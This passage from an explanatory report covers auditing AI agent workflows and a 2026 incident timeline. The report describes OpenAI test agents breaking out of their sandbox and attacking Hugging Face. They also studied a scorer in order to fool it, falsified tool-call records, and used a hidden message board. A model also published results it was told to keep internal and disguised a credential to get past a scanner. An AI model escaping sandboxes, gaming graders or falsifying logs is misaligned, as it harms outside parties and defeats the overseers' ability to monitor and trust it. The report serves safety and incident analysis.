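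This guarantee is an average over cases like those used for calibration, so it isn't the probability that the set is right about one particular incident. Calibration also needs runs for which the true counterfactual is known. A company can't rerun a past day with a different prompt, so it would have to calibrate on simulated incidents, which may not resemble real ones. The experiments involved a single agent that took one configuration action, and Farzaneh and colleagues leave workflows with several agents to future work.

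The interventional answer is enough for most decisions about repairs, because a company that changes a prompt wants to know how often future runs will break the rule. The counterfactual question matters when someone has to account for a particular incident. A customer whose data leaked may ask whether a missing safeguard would have protected them, and knowing that it works 60% of the time only partly answers that question.

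### Which steps are worth rerunning?

Rerunning every step quickly becomes impractical. For a trace of 200 events, 20 reruns per event would add up to 4,000. Cha and colleagues try to predict which events matter before rerunning anything. Their software turns a trace into a graph of messages, tool calls, memory entries and handovers. It calculates 13 features of each event, such as how central it is in the graph, whether agents disagreed at that point, and how new its content was. A statistical model trained on earlier replays combines these features to rank the events.

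They tested it on 37 groups of traces in which the replay software had removed each event in turn and measured how much the rest of the run changed. They report the share of the most influential events that appeared among a method's first five choices:

| Method | Replays per trace | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Five random events | 0 | 45% |
| Simple weighted sum of the features | 0 | 73% |
| Trying candidates by replay | 11.8 | 91% |
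| Statistical model, on groups of traces it had not been trained on | 0 | 93% |

The 93% comes from a separate evaluation, so it does not show that prediction beats replay. In that evaluation, the simplest comparison method, choosing the most central events, scored 74% instead of 65%. Cha and colleagues say that replay is more accurate, given enough replays. The statistical model's clearest gain was over the weighted sum, which missed every influential event in one group of programming tasks with tools, while the model found them all.

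Most of the traces were adapted from question-answering, summarising and programming datasets, not recorded from companies' workflows, and the replays were deterministic. Removing an event is also a poor test for some governance violations. In the quarterly-report run, part of the problem was an approval that never took place, and software that can only remove events can't measure the effect of a missing one.

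A company investigating a known violation can often narrow the search without any prediction. The e-mail rule refers to restricted reads, approvals and outside messages, so an investigator could start with *s*₄ and *s*₇ and the handovers before them. The ranking would be more useful when a task has failed and no such rule identifies the relevant steps.

### Testing a new rule on old logs

Before a company enforces a new rule, it can check what the rule would have done in past runs. If the policy is deterministic, like those of Kaptein and colleagues, and the log contains everything the policy needs, the policy engine can use the stored steps to calculate the same verdicts it would have reached live.

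These verdicts are reliable only up to the first intervention in each run. Suppose that in an old run the mail agent sent three unapproved e-mails to the consultancy. A new rule applied to the log would flag all three, but it would have prevented three violations only if the agent had kept trying in the same way. After the first refusal, the agent might have asked a manager, given up, or put the report in a shared folder. The log records only what the agent did after its first e-mail went through. Li and colleagues point out that their conversations have the same limit, since a user who had received a different reply might have written something else next.

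Old logs can still put limits on what a rule would cost. In an invented example, a company tests the e-mail rule on 1,000 old runs:

| Runs | Number | Tasks completed without the rule | Tasks completed with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule never intervenes | 960 | 900 | 900 |
| Rule intervenes at least once | 40 | 38 | Between 0 and 40 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 938 | Between 900 and 940 |

The 960 runs in which the rule didn't intervene would have gone exactly as they did, so the rule could have lowered the completion rate from 93.8% to 90% at worst. If that loss is acceptable, the company doesn't need to know how the agents would have reacted. If the rule had intervened in 400 of the 1,000 runs, the range of possible completion rates would have been far too wide to help.

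This calculation assumes that the runs don't affect one another. An intervention in one run could change what an agent saves to its memory, or which side of an information barrier it has received data from, and so change a later run that the rule didn't directly affect. The calculation also assumes that the company leaves the agents' prompts unchanged. If it adds the new rule to the prompts, every run could differ from its first model call onwards, and the old logs would no longer show what the agents would do.

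Loosening a rule is harder to test. If the old policy engine blocked an e-mail and the agent gave up, the log doesn't show what the agent would have done after sending it.

### Flag-only trials

In a flag-only trial, the policy engine checks live runs and records what it would have done, but never intervenes. Kaptein and colleagues recommend this as a cautious way to start new policies. Unlike a test on old logs, the trial uses the current models and tasks, and the company can record any fields the logs lacked. Reviewers can also ask the people involved about a flagged run while they still remember it. If the rule flags 40 runs in a month and reviewers find that 10 were harmless, the company learns that a quarter of the interruptions would have been unnecessary.

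A flag-only trial blocks nothing, so it doesn't show how the agents react to a refusal. After the first flag in a run, the record, like an old log, doesn't show what would have happened if the rule had been enforced. The trial also lets every violation through, which may be acceptable for a rule about the wording of reports but not for one about revenue figures. For the e-mail rule, the company could instead hold each flagged message for a manager, although the agents would then be reacting to the delay and the manager's decision.

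Reruns can fill part of the gap. The company can take the 40 runs that the rule flagged, restore each to the point just before its first flag, and let the rule block the action while the agents continue with dummy tools. Rerunning each of these 20 times takes 800 partial reruns, compared with 20,000 full reruns if all 1,000 runs were repeated 20 times. The results would show how often the agents ask for approval, give up or look for a way round the rule. The company still has to invent the managers' replies to approval requests, and if those replies are unrealistic, the agents may behave differently than they would at work.

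Once the rule seems safe to enforce, the company can measure more directly how much enforcing it reduces task completion by blocking the flagged action in a randomly chosen half of the runs and only flagging it in the rest. The two groups are comparable up to the first flag, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the block. With 40 flagged runs a month, though, each group would have 20, and the company would need several months to detect anything smaller than a large drop in completed tasks.

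## How quickly were violations noticed and stopped in the incidents of 2026?

Outside planned trials, a company learns about a violation only when evidence turns up, sometimes months later. The table covers seven incidents from 2026. Where only the month is known, it gives the delay as a range from the shortest to the longest possible.

| Incident | Act | First noticed | Contained | Disclosed | Delay |
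|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal agent at Meta exposes data | March | Unknown | After two hours | Unknown | 2 hours from act to containment |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | 91–120 days from first act to disclosure |
| OpenAI case involving Australia's Medicare portal | June | Unknown (OpenAI knew in August) | Unknown | To the government in September | 32–91 days until OpenAI knew, 63–121 until the government did |
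| OpenAI's long-horizon model publishes results without permission | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 20 July | Unknown |
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal software store | 26 June | 5 July, by OpenAI | 5 July | By 26 August | 9 days from act to containment |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | About 2 days to containment, 9 until OpenAI knew |
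| OpenAI's agents break into more of its own systems | 19 July | 19 July, by OpenAI | From 19 July | By 26 August | 5 hours 34 minutes from alert to first attempt to stop the tests |

The dates for the Meta, Anthropic and Medicare cases are too imprecise to show much about monitoring. In the Meta case, the data was exposed for two hours, but somebody may have noticed well before the exposure ended. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic's misconfigured tests dated back to April, but did not say when Anthropic noticed each breach. In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have known for one day or for two months before it told the government.

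The attack on Hugging Face is much better documented, because OpenAI published a technical report and let outside investigators read the agents' transcripts.

### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to use a shared internal store of software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet.

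According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had noticed related behaviour three times before the attack:

- Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. The report mentions no response.
- On 27 June, 14 days before, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
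- On 5 July, six days before, responders investigated a crash of the software store and discovered that agents had taken it over. OpenAI rebuilt the store, withdrew the login that the agents shared, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet again.

Before the attack, OpenAI's main problem was deciding what to do about the warnings. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see its significance on 5 and 6 July. The repairs dealt with the weakness that the agents had used, but the next agents had the same kind of task, were just as persistent, and found another weakness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early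 signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Who noticed the attack, and who stopped it

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Reviewing a monitor's alerts the next morning would be too slow for an attack like this.

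Hugging Face noticed first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, whose website summarises the company's own timeline. Most of the activity had already ended by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Nobody has explained why, though *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) suggests that some outside process killed them. Containment within two days was therefore partly due to luck.

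Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The events showed what the attacker did, but not whose model it was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

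OpenAI discovered its part through a different violation, in which agents in later test runs were breaking into OpenAI's systems. A security tool reported unusual account activity at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after the agents first extracted Hugging Face's data. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that security tool.

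On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the storage account the agents had used. Neither company could have made the connection from its own logs alone. A shared trace identifier wouldn't have helped, because agents that break into another company's servers have no reason to pass one on.

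The date of containment depends on which of three steps is counted as containment. OpenAI blocked the test entirely on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had initially missed.

Even the order of early events is uncertain. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as relayed by Dubach, the agents ran a command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed case of such control was at 11:34. The two companies may be referring to different machines or counting different evidence, but an auditor would have to resolve the discrepancy before relying on either time.

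### How three investigators read the record

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

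OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most were fragments of files, and reassembling them left the investigators with about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They also received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need almost 200,000 hours to read them all.

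The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Its agents sorted messages by subject, searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, and picked out passages for the investigators to check. The work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators looked for the agent that had written each of 100 random messages. They concluded that agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, many transcripts had missing parts, partly because resets of the agents' environments had erased recent activity. Most transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls.

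The choice of transcripts mattered too. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, which favoured agents deeply involved in it. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they significantly revised their report as they received more data, although some findings still rest on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts.

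The investigation's greatest weakness is that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case did not say clearly that an agent's conduct was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but are not confident that they would have detected them. They are less sure of their conclusions here than in simpler incidents, where people can read the transcripts themselves.

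### What did the agents want?

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers so they could pass the test. OpenAI's August report also describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

The investigators based this partly on 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 97 of them as showing an interest in the scorer, and of 89 as showing an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60% as motivated by the scorer and about 30% by solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

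Other evidence supports their conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They did not submit these answers, because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not built this check, but the agents were trying to fool it. They therefore had good reason to study the scorer and little reason to steal answers they already had.

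The investigators have stronger evidence that agents knew the attack was outside their task, since many wrote this down. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

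OpenAI's records help explain why the agents cheated. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training and found that some runs had rewarded it for probing systems it was not meant to use. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also cover those causes and test whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

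OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the warnings and the quality of its safeguards, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

### Records that the agents had falsified

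In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls, so the record showed a command or result different from the real one. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but they can't rule out subtler cases.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. A hash chain would not have helped, since it protects an entry only after the recorder has written it. To find an entry that was false when it was written, a company that relies on traces needs a second record from outside the agent's environment, such as a gateway's log.

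### What monitoring whole sequences catches

OpenAI's July account of pausing and restoring its long-horizon model describes the incidents that led to the pause. In one, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for posting them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea, and six later record entries cite it.

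Monitoring sequences of actions is attractive because of that hour. A monitor that recognised the repeated attempts to get out could have paused the run before anything became public. Afterwards, even a fast response could not make the idea private again. In another incident, the model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner and wrote openly that it was doing so.

In the reruns described earlier, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, but they missed a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI rated this miss "low-severity" which fits the outcome, but a company might reasonably rate it by the damage the command could have done.

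OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The account is compatible with the delay in finding that link, because OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents and much less on research tests such as ExploitGym.

OpenAI has since extended monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to the training and testing of its leading models. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim about an incident it had already studied, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The three earlier warnings also show that an alert does not guarantee a response.

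A new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the monitor. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The alert was correct, so under the new rule they would have been expected to pause the test, within about an hour of the activity if everything worked as planned. OpenAI is still working on software to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

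### Why published delays can mislead

These seven incidents are a selected sample, so their average delay is a poor guide to how quickly violations are noticed and stopped in general. Companies tend to publish cases that harmed an outsider, became public anyway, or were serious enough to need an explanation. If a policy engine blocks an unapproved e-mail in a few milliseconds, the company will rarely report it.

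The effect can be large. Suppose companies stop 950 of 1,000 violations within a minute and take a week to stop the other 50. If they publish 1% of the quick cases and half of the slow ones, readers will learn of about 10 quick cases and 25 slow ones. They would conclude that most violations last a week, although 95% ended within a minute.

Leaving out unnoticed violations biases the sample in the opposite direction, because they have the longest delays. OpenAI found some of its agents' earlier misconduct during training only because the attack led it to search old transcripts.
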